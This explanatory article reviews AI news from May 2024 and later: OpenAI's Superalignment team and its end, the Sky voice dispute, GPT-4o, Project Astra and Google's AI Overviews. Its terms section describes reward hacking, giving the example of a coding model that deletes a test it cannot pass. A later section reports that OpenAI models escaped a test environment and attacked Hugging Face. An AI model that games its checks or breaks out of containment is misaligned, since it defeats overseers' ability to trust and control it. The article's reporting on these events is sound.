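# Wired's AI reporting in May 2024: the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, GPT-4o and Microsoft Recall

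## Wired and the AI news of May 2024

Wired is an American magazine about new technology and its effects on culture, business and politics. Over two weeks in May 2024, it covered several AI stories. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a new model and lost both leaders of its team for controlling future AI. The actress Scarlett Johansson objected to one of ChatGPT's voices. Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results in the United States, and Microsoft announced a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots of what the user is doing. This account is based on what other outlets and researchers reported and cited from Wired's stories, not on the articles themselves.

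### The magazine

Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe, two Americans who had been working on a technology magazine in Amsterdam, launched Wired in San Francisco in January 1993. The magazine championed the digital revolution as much as it reported on it. Rossetto wrote in his launch editorial that "the Digital Revolution is whipping through our lives like ...". At the time, fewer than 10 million people used the internet. The founders lost control of the company in 1998, and the publisher Condé Nast bought the magazine that year for $90 million. The website went to another owner, and Condé Nast did not acquire it until 2006.

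Some of Wired's early faith in technology lasted, though less than the magazine's reputation might suggest. *AI and cybersecurity* (2024), a study of Wired's articles on that subject, cites work by Nachtwey and Seidl on "solutionism", the belief that technology alone can solve social problems. They looked for it in the public statements of technology leaders, in Wired articles from 1994 to 2018 and in the Harvard Business Review, and found it widespread among the leaders, less common in Wired and marginal in the Review.

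Condé Nast announced Katie Drummond as Wired's new global editorial director in August 2023. Drummond had started at Wired as an intern in 2009, covering military research for its national security blog, and had since worked at The Verge, Bloomberg, Gizmodo and Vice. Drummond set up a politics team, and in 2025 the magazine became known for breaking stories about Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. That year Wired also removed work by a supposed freelancer, Margaux Blanchard, after an editor at another publication concluded that it was AI-generated.

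Will Knight, a senior writer who had earlier covered AI for MIT Technology Review, reported on it for Wired in 2024. Andy Greenberg, Lily Hay Newman and Matt Burgess covered security.

### Some terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems rather than writing those goals into them line by line. A scoring process rewards some of the system's outputs, and training adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. The system may learn to score well in a way nobody wanted, as when a coding model deletes a test it cannot pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. It may also learn a goal that happened to match the intended one during training but diverges from it in new conditions, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

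Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. The distinction matters because much of alignment training depends on people judging whether an output is good, and they may not be able to judge the output of a superintelligent system. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling such a system.

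GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024, is a multimodal model, meaning it handles several kinds of input or output, such as text, images and sound.

### Altman's removal and return

The background to the departures of May 2024 begins with OpenAI's founding as a non-profit in 2015. In 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the profit-making company that sold ChatGPT. Its bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning. Three directors had left earlier that year, leaving six: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders.

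On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Without Sutskever's vote, the board would have split evenly. Sutskever also told Brockman about the decision and defended it to the staff. Brockman resigned the same day.

After removing Altman, the board named Mira Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered Altman and his allies a new research team. By November 20, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly apologized for his part in the removal. Altman returned as chief executive on November 22, days after his removal, under a new board that did not include Sutskever.

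The board's reasons for removing Altman are still disputed. Employees had disagreed for years over how to weigh safety against commercial growth, but an internal memo ruled out "malfeasance", and Shear denied that disagreements had led to the removal. A law firm's inquiry concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the outside directors who had voted to remove him, said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board a dossier of about 70 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, particularly about safety.

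So when Sutskever left OpenAI, six months after the failed removal, few people could read it as an ordinary change of job.

### The sequence of events

- **May 13:** OpenAI releases GPT-4o.
- **May 14:** Google opens I/O, its yearly developer conference, and introduces AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, to users in the United States. Sutskever announces his departure from OpenAI on the same day.
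- **May 14–17:** Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigns and then criticises the company's priorities in public.
- **May 17:** News outlets report that OpenAI has dissolved the Superalignment team, less than a year after forming it.
- **May 20:** OpenAI withdraws Sky, the ChatGPT voice that Johansson said sounded like her. Microsoft announces Recall, the Windows 11 feature that stores screenshots and makes them searchable.
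- **June:** After an outcry from security researchers, Microsoft decides to leave Recall off unless the user turns it on, and then postpones its general release.

### How the press covered AI risk

By May 2024, AI had been a big story for a year and a half. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Coverage rose tenfold, and sentences about AI more often linked it to danger. Wired was not in the sample, which was selected by traffic and excluded sites that required a subscription. The paper acknowledges that specialist titles such as Wired may have as much influence on expert debate.

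Danger here mostly did not mean extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 16,312 articles on the harms of AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Half of them (50.6%) dealt with societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third with legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, came up in 7.24%. Even that figure probably runs high. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the material, and when they checked it against statements they had labelled by hand, it caught 95% of the existential ones, but a quarter of what it put in that category belonged elsewhere. (The instructions printed in the paper's appendix define existential threats as unequal access to AI, which looks like a copying slip.)

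Wired does appear in a second sample by the same three researchers. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. Wired supplied 435 of them, or 5.45% of the American articles, and only five American outlets supplied more. Across the American sample, 37% of articles covered socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

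That last category is much wider than alignment. It covers AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, as well as unreliable software, decisions nobody can explain and the welfare of AI systems. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable systems, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control. The study groups Wired with the outlets slightly left of centre and has no separate result for it. The sample also leans towards free articles, since the researchers' software retrieved only 17.5% of the pages it tried, partly because of paywalls.

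*Exploring the Relationship between the Coverage of AI in WIRED Magazine* (Moriniello and colleagues, 2024) used two programs that score words as positive or negative to measure the tone of 4,265 articles Wired had tagged "artificial intelligence" between January 2018 and April 2023. The articles were mostly positive. Both positive and negative scores grew over the five years, which the researchers took as a sign of polarisation.

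Longer articles alone could push both lines up, because the monthly scores divide the total number of positive or negative words by the number of articles, not by their length. The study also found that articles were more positive the more often they used the phrase "artificial intelligence", but a program that counts "intelligence" as a positive word would produce that pattern by itself. A quarter of the articles never used the phrase or its abbreviation, mostly because they used narrower terms such as "machine learning".

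*AI and cybersecurity* took the opposite approach, a close reading of 30 articles picked from 138 that Wired published between March 2023 and April 2024. The researchers judged that the magazine favoured technical fixes and quoted mainly government officials, security experts and companies. Non-Western voices were scarce. The researchers found only one ordinary person quoted who was affected by the events described, a Turkish victim of a cryptocurrency theft. The sample is small, and they chose it partly by the articles' titles. A search for "cybersecurity" will also turn up stories for which reporters would naturally call officials and security firms. The findings therefore describe Wired's security reporting better than its AI coverage in general, and the sample ends a month before the events of May 2024.

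Other outlets have drawn similar complaints. Nielsen (2024), then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reviewed the research in an article that Nieman Lab republished on May 23, 2024, the same week as the Sky and Recall stories. He concluded that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage and that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value. A small number of journalists also produce much of the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Hekman of 3,098 articles published over 11 years by four outlets, including Wired, which found that one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of them.

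Some research finds less hype. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found fascination with ChatGPT, but also much tension and uncertainty about where AI was heading. This is compatible with findings of more hype, since a reporter can doubt that a technology will turn out well while accepting its maker's account of what it can do.

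Another worry is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *AI and cybersecurity* found this argument in Wired's articles too. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested it in an experiment. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times. The existential stories did not distract people from the immediate harms. This result concerns readers, and an editor with a fixed number of reporters may still have to choose between the two kinds of story.

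## The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

### What the team was for

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, led by Sutskever and Leike, then the company's head of alignment. The usual way of aligning chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on people to rate their outputs. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that people could not reliably supervise a superintelligence this way. The company thought one could arrive within the decade.

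The company gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it at very large scale to work out how to align more capable systems. To do this, the team would use AI to help people judge outputs too difficult to judge alone. It would also search models for bad behaviour and deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its tests could catch them.

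OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI. The 20% was based on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would be a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably count work done outside the Superalignment team towards the 20%.

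In December 2023 the team published an experiment on the supervision problem. Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superintelligence, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor. The researchers trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The large model could have copied the mistakes, but the researchers hoped it had learned enough in its earlier training to grasp the task and do better than its supervisor.

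To measure this, they also trained the large model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do. Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the large one gets 90% after training on correct answers but 75% after training on the small model's labels. The large model has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on a set of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the researchers changed the training to encourage confident predictions.

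The methods worked much less well for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is close to how companies align chatbots. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks, whereas a superhuman model may have no such examples. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, found that the quality of the weak supervisor limits how well the strong model can do, and that too much training on weak labels makes the strong model fit their errors.

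### May 14 to 18, 2024

Sutskever announced his departure on X on Tuesday, May 14, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. He wrote that he was confident the company would develop AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Altman named Jakub Pachocki, the research director, as the new chief scientist. Leike posted "I resigned" within hours of Sutskever's announcement. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI exec calls out Sam Altman for choosing 'shiny products'* (2024) dates Leike's post to Tuesday night, while Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to May 15. The difference may only reflect time zones.

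On Friday, May 17, Wired reported that the Superalignment team was gone. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, Wired reported that OpenAI's other research groups would absorb the team's work. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. He already ran the team that fine-tuned models after their main training.

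Leike explained the resignation in a long thread on X the same day. A Verge report, which Ask Studies (2024) reposted as *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*, says that the thread followed Wired's story but also that Leike posted on Friday morning, so the two came out close together.

CNBC's *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks* (Field, 2024), published at 1:29 p.m. Eastern time, credited Wired with reporting the news first. According to Newsio's *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks* (2024), an anonymous source had confirmed the closure to CNBC and said that some members were moving to other teams. NE Herald's *OpenAI dissolves team overseeing security of future AI models* (2024) reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg in a statement that it was integrating the team's members into its research projects. *Top OpenAI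 researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article time-stamped 12:03 p.m., credited Bloomberg for the news. Wired was probably first, but not by long, and its reporting was not the only evidence of the closure.

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) also gave the company's account, adding that the change had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI was already breaking up the team before its leaders resigned. Fortune later reported that the company told the roughly 25 remaining members about the change only after Leike had left. Both accounts could be true if managers started moving the work before they announced it.

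In the thread, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over the company's "core priorities". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

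Altman replied that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do", and he promised a longer post. Brockman published that post, signed "Sam and Greg", on Saturday morning. It said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and called for rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called the statement "lengthy but ultimately vague".

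### The missing computing power

Leike's account and OpenAI's are partly compatible, since a company can spread safety researchers across its other teams and still give their work less priority. The best evidence on priority came from Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published by Fortune on May 21. Six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to 20%. Its quarterly allocation of computing power was far smaller, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between allocations. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

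One of the six said that OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. If OpenAI meant the second, it had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, because three of the four years remained. But it is hard to see why a company that intended to keep the promise would refuse extra chips to a team so far below the target. Fortune's reporting is stronger evidence for Leike's complaint about compute than for a broken promise.

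Five of the six sources said the shortages worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after that, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its share. But the sixth source said the problems had existed from the start, when Sutskever was still chief scientist and a director.

All six spoke anonymously and described the dispute from the team's side. Some feared losing their jobs and others their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it, and departing staff who refused to sign would also lose theirs. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would change the paperwork. Because of these terms, a polite farewell like Sutskever's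 is weak evidence that a departing researcher was satisfied.

OpenAI's argument for spreading safety work across the company was a common one. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered safety teams, saying the work was better done throughout the company. Critics replied that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, in The Information, took OpenAI's argument seriously.

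The argument is more convincing for current models than for superintelligence. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model can get its faults fixed before release. But the Superalignment team was working on a problem that might not affect any product for years, and a group preparing a launch has little reason to use its chips for that. Kahn read Altman and Brockman's reply as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones.

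The law professor Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, went further, arguing that the resignations made sense only if OpenAI had stopped supporting the team's work. Salib reasoned that if the work had become unnecessary, Leike and Sutskever could have moved to other well-paid research at the company. Instead, they had given up perhaps the best place in the world to work on a danger they took very seriously.

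This assumes that Leike and Sutskever had nowhere comparable to go, but Leike joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, that same month. In June, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would release no product before a safe superintelligence. Sutskever also had an obvious personal reason to leave after voting to remove Altman. The resignations are good evidence that Leike had lost confidence in OpenAI, but they don't establish that the company had abandoned safety.

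### Who stayed and who left

OpenAI needed its researchers to stay if it was going to continue the work in other teams, but Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported in August that many had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than an organised walkout.

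The figure is one former employee's estimate, made after leaving, and it covers a wider group than the Superalignment team. Departures of named researchers are easier to check. Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had left by August, so counting Leike and Sutskever, at least five of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors were gone.

Schulman also left, about three months after taking over the research, and joined Anthropic to focus on alignment. His departure fits poorly with OpenAI's account of an orderly handover. However, Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI told Fortune that it was proud of its safety record.

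OpenAI had meanwhile created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on safety and security decisions. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as a new team under Altman "with the same charge" as the Superalignment team, but that team had done research.

In February 2025 Schulman moved again, to Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. He is the lab's chief scientist. Sutskever became chief executive of Safe Superintelligence later in 2025, and in July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia said it would invest $5 billion in the company.

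### Later reorganisations

In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare for the risks of AGI. In early 2026 it also disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

The second closure, of mission alignment, differed from the one in May 2024. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* quotes OpenAI describing mission alignment as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganisation. The closure is little evidence of how much technical alignment research the company was doing.

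The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, is a closer parallel. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological, cyber and other risks separately. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety.

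CTech reported that Brockman promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", similar to a promise OpenAI made in 2024. Leike again accused the company of putting shiny products first. Weeks before the change, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Yet in early August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model because of its hacking abilities, showing that the company could still hold back a product for safety reasons.

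### The Musk v. OpenAI trial

Some of this history came up in court in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying its non-profit mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers at the outset that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reports that Musk still raised those risks.

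Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI readiness, testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. She left after the company closed her team because she saw no other role there that would let her do the work she wanted. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would also close, but OpenAI had dissolved it months earlier. Her testimony is therefore better evidence of how an employee saw the company's direction than of the order of events.

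Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said in a recorded deposition that the board had doubted whether it could trust what he told it. Witnesses for the other side disputed that OpenAI had given up its safety commitments. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reported that Achiam was one of them. Altman argued that only a for-profit structure could raise the money needed to develop safe and powerful AI.

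OpenAI won on May 18, 2026, because Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found he had missed the three-year limit for bringing the claims and did not rule on their merits. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or neglected safety. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

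### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's next public dispute with its safety staff concerned what they could share with outsiders. On October 1, 2026, the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees who, it said, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups disputing the company's account.

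Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

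OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required "a high degree of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company did not say what information the three had mishandled. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable confidentiality rule or lost their jobs for cooperating too openly with an evaluator the company had invited.

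## GPT-4o, the Sky voice and Google I/O

### One model instead of three

On May 13, 2024, the day before Sutskever announced his departure, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation at close to human speed.

ChatGPT had offered voices since September 2023, but its language model received only text. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes a chain of three models. The first transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud. The models ran in sequence, so an answer took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The transcript also left out tone of voice, so if a user said "great" sarcastically, GPT-4 received only the word "great". GPT-4 also could not detect background noise or multiple speakers, and it could not laugh or sing.

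OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text, images and sound together, so a single neural network took in speech and produced the spoken reply. This let the model respond to a user's tone and vary its own. The average response time fell to 320 milliseconds.

Those figures come from OpenAI, and few outsiders could check them in May, when the company released only the text and image features. Paying subscribers generally got the new voice mode in September 2024. Until then, anyone who chose Sky in ChatGPT was still using the old chain of models.

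OpenAI has since changed the design again. Wright (2026) reported in *The Future Is Always Listening* the release of GPT-Live-1 in July 2026. In earlier systems, the large model could not start work until a separate detector registered that the user had finished speaking. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, and it consults a separate model such as GPT-5.5 on harder questions without interrupting the conversation. This restores some of the split between models that GPT-4o removed, although the model that speaks now also processes the user's audio.

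### Project Astra

Google showed its own talking assistant, Project Astra, at I/O on May 14. In a video, an employee walked around a London office, pointing a phone camera at things and asking about them. Astra named part of a loudspeaker, explained some code on a screen and identified the neighbourhood from the view through a window. It also correctly answered where the employee had left a pair of glasses, which the camera had passed earlier in the walk. The system could recall earlier footage because it continuously encoded the video and combined it with the speech in a searchable timeline.

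OpenAI's presenters had GPT-4o tell a story with more and more drama, while Google's demonstration of Astra concentrated on sight and memory. OpenAI gave its demonstration live. Google showed a video that it said was filmed in real time. It had reason to say so because a December 2023 video for its Gemini model had drawn criticism for editing that made the model look faster and more fluent than it was. Astra was a research prototype, and Google did not add live camera conversations to its Gemini app until 2025.

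### The Sky dispute

Altman's interest in Scarlett Johansson went back to 2023. In the 2013 film *Her*, Johansson voices an AI assistant that a lonely man falls in love with. Altman had called *Her* his favourite science fiction film, according to *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT* (Jones, 2024).

OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's dates. Altman spoke to Johansson on September 11, 2023 about becoming a sixth ChatGPT voice, and she declined a week later. Sky and four other voices were released to the public on September 25. On May 10, 2024, Altman contacted her team to ask her to reconsider. Johansson said this was two days before the GPT-4o demonstration, but by OpenAI's date it was three. She said the demonstration took place before they could talk. Altman marked the demonstration by posting one word on X, "her".

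A week later, Johansson said publicly that Sky sounded so much like her that her closest friends could not tell the difference, and that Altman's post had suggested the similarity was intentional. Her lawyers had written to OpenAI twice, asking exactly how it had made the voice. *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024) reported her statement at 8:16 p.m. Eastern time on May 20, though some accounts date the statement to May 21. OpenAI had already paused Sky, which it says it did on Sunday, May 19. Most of the coverage came the next day.

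Altman replied that the voice "was never intended to resemble hers", and apologised for not communicating better.

### Whether OpenAI copied the voice

Many people online suspected that OpenAI had built Sky from Johansson's recordings, though her statement did not accuse the company of this. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* provided the best evidence against the suspicion. It drew on documents, interviews with people involved in the casting, and brief recordings of another actress's first voice test. The actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky, and OpenAI had hired her months before Altman approached Johansson.

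OpenAI supplied the documents, so it could choose what to show. The actress and her agent also remained anonymous, for her safety. Still, if the basic story were false, the casting directors and the agent would all have to be lying, and the recordings would be hard to explain.

NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) describes an acoustic test by a speech laboratory at Arizona State University. The researchers used several AI models to compare audio of Sky from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others.

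Roughly a dozen of the 600 actresses, or 2%, were still as close to Sky as Johansson was, or closer. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson. OpenAI had also been looking for a warm, engaging voice, which would make a resemblance to some film stars more likely than to others. The laboratory estimated the same vocal tract length for Sky and Johansson, but found Sky slightly higher in pitch and less breathy, and much more expressive than Johansson's ordinary speech. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) reported a second comparison, which found no match between Sky and Johansson's real voice.

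### Whether OpenAI wanted a likeness

A company can seek a resemblance to someone's voice without copying it, by hiring an actor who sounds similar. In its casting call, OpenAI asked for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45, with "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. It did not ask for a Johansson soundalike. The actress who voiced Sky told her agent that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*.

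Joanne Jang, who led work on the behaviour of OpenAI's models, told The Washington Post that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had made the decisions about the voices. Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting. Murati told NPR that she had not known what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing her with Sky.

For months the resemblance attracted little attention. Popular Science's *OpenAI pulls ChatGPT voice that’s totally ‘not an imitation of Scarlett Johansson’* reported that most users did not seem to notice or mind. A few had noticed, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes an earlier comparison that called Sky "somewhat similar" to Johansson.

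However, the records cover only the casting in 2023, while Johansson was reacting to the 2024 demonstration, by which time Sky had become far more expressive. OpenAI acknowledges that its voice actors did further work for GPT-4o. Evidence of how it directed that work, and whether anyone had *Her* in mind by then, would be more relevant to the performance Johansson heard than the original casting call is.

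Altman asked Johansson twice to voice ChatGPT, the second time so close to the launch that Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told The Washington Post that OpenAI would have to explain it in court. OpenAI says Altman wanted her as an additional voice later on. The requests do not show that Sky was an imitation, and Altman would have had less reason to ask if he already had a satisfactory copy. His post is harder to defend because he published it days after asking the film's star to reconsider, although it may have referred to talking computers in general.

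There is strong evidence that OpenAI did not cast Sky to imitate Johansson. The evidence is much weaker on whether Altman later noticed the resemblance and was happy to take advantage of it.

### What the law forbids

In the United States, a person's control over commercial use of their voice comes mostly from state law. The closest precedent is the singer Bette Midler's lawsuit against Ford. Midler had refused to sing in a car advertisement, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful, even though the advertisement didn't use Midler's recordings.

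Johansson would therefore have needed to show that people recognised the voice as hers and, if the court followed Midler's case closely, that OpenAI had imitated it on purpose. She would not have needed to prove copying. Mitch Glazier, head of the American record industry's trade association, thought she might have a strong case. Android Authority (2024) reported that lawyers still saw a possible claim after the casting records came out. The records would have helped OpenAI, though, because an actress using her natural voice is in a different position from a singer told to impersonate someone. The legal blog TechnoLlama argued that she had no case in Britain. British law gives people no publicity right in their voices, and OpenAI had not advertised Sky as Johansson.

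No court has ruled on the matter. von Keitz (2025), in *Can celebrities lose the right to their voice?*, wrote that the issues "remain in dispute", but the dispute has involved lawyers' letters rather than a lawsuit. All-In Predictions (2025), an anonymous site that tracks forecasts, found that Johansson had not sued by the end of November 2025. The site is a weak source, but a suit against OpenAI would have been major news, and there is no sign of one since.

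Johansson had also called for legislation. The main federal proposal, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) traces it to a 2023 draft, before the dispute over Sky, followed by bills in 2024, 2025 and May 2026. Tennessee had also passed a similar state law before the dispute.

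The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the latest version on June 18, 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), it would ban distributing unauthorised deepfakes, except in parody, news and documentaries, and platforms could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures in support. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid the penalties. On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, citing free speech, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported.

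The bill might not have helped Johansson anyway. It targets digital replicas of real people, and Sky was a replica of someone who had agreed to it. The committee added some protection for coincidental resemblances, but only for resemblances to people who are not famous, so a star could still go to court over whether a resemblance was a coincidence.

The simpler version of the story was still appearing in August 2026, when TechRadar's *When I heard the released demo, I was shocked* described Sky as an impersonation of Johansson and did not mention the other actress.

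### AI Overviews

Google's trouble that month came from AI Overviews, a product already in use, which it had tested with volunteers for a year before the American launch. The system runs searches related to the user's question, and a language model summarizes the results. This should make it less likely to invent facts than a chatbot that answers without searching, but the summary can be no better than the pages it is based on.

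Within days, people were sharing absurd examples. One overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea from an old joke on Reddit. Another, drawn from the satirical newspaper The Onion, advised eating at least one small rock a day.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded on May 30 that some of the screenshots were fake but accepted that others were real. Google said the rock answer came from a "data void", meaning that hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, so the system found satire. Google limited its use of satire and of advice from forums, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question. It also said that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries. An answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy, so that figure doesn't show how often overviews were wrong.

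Google did not withdraw AI Overviews, and by 2025 the feature had well over a billion users a month. The most useful accuracy test since then is one the AI company Oumi ran for The New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. But in February, more than half of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, a larger share than in October.

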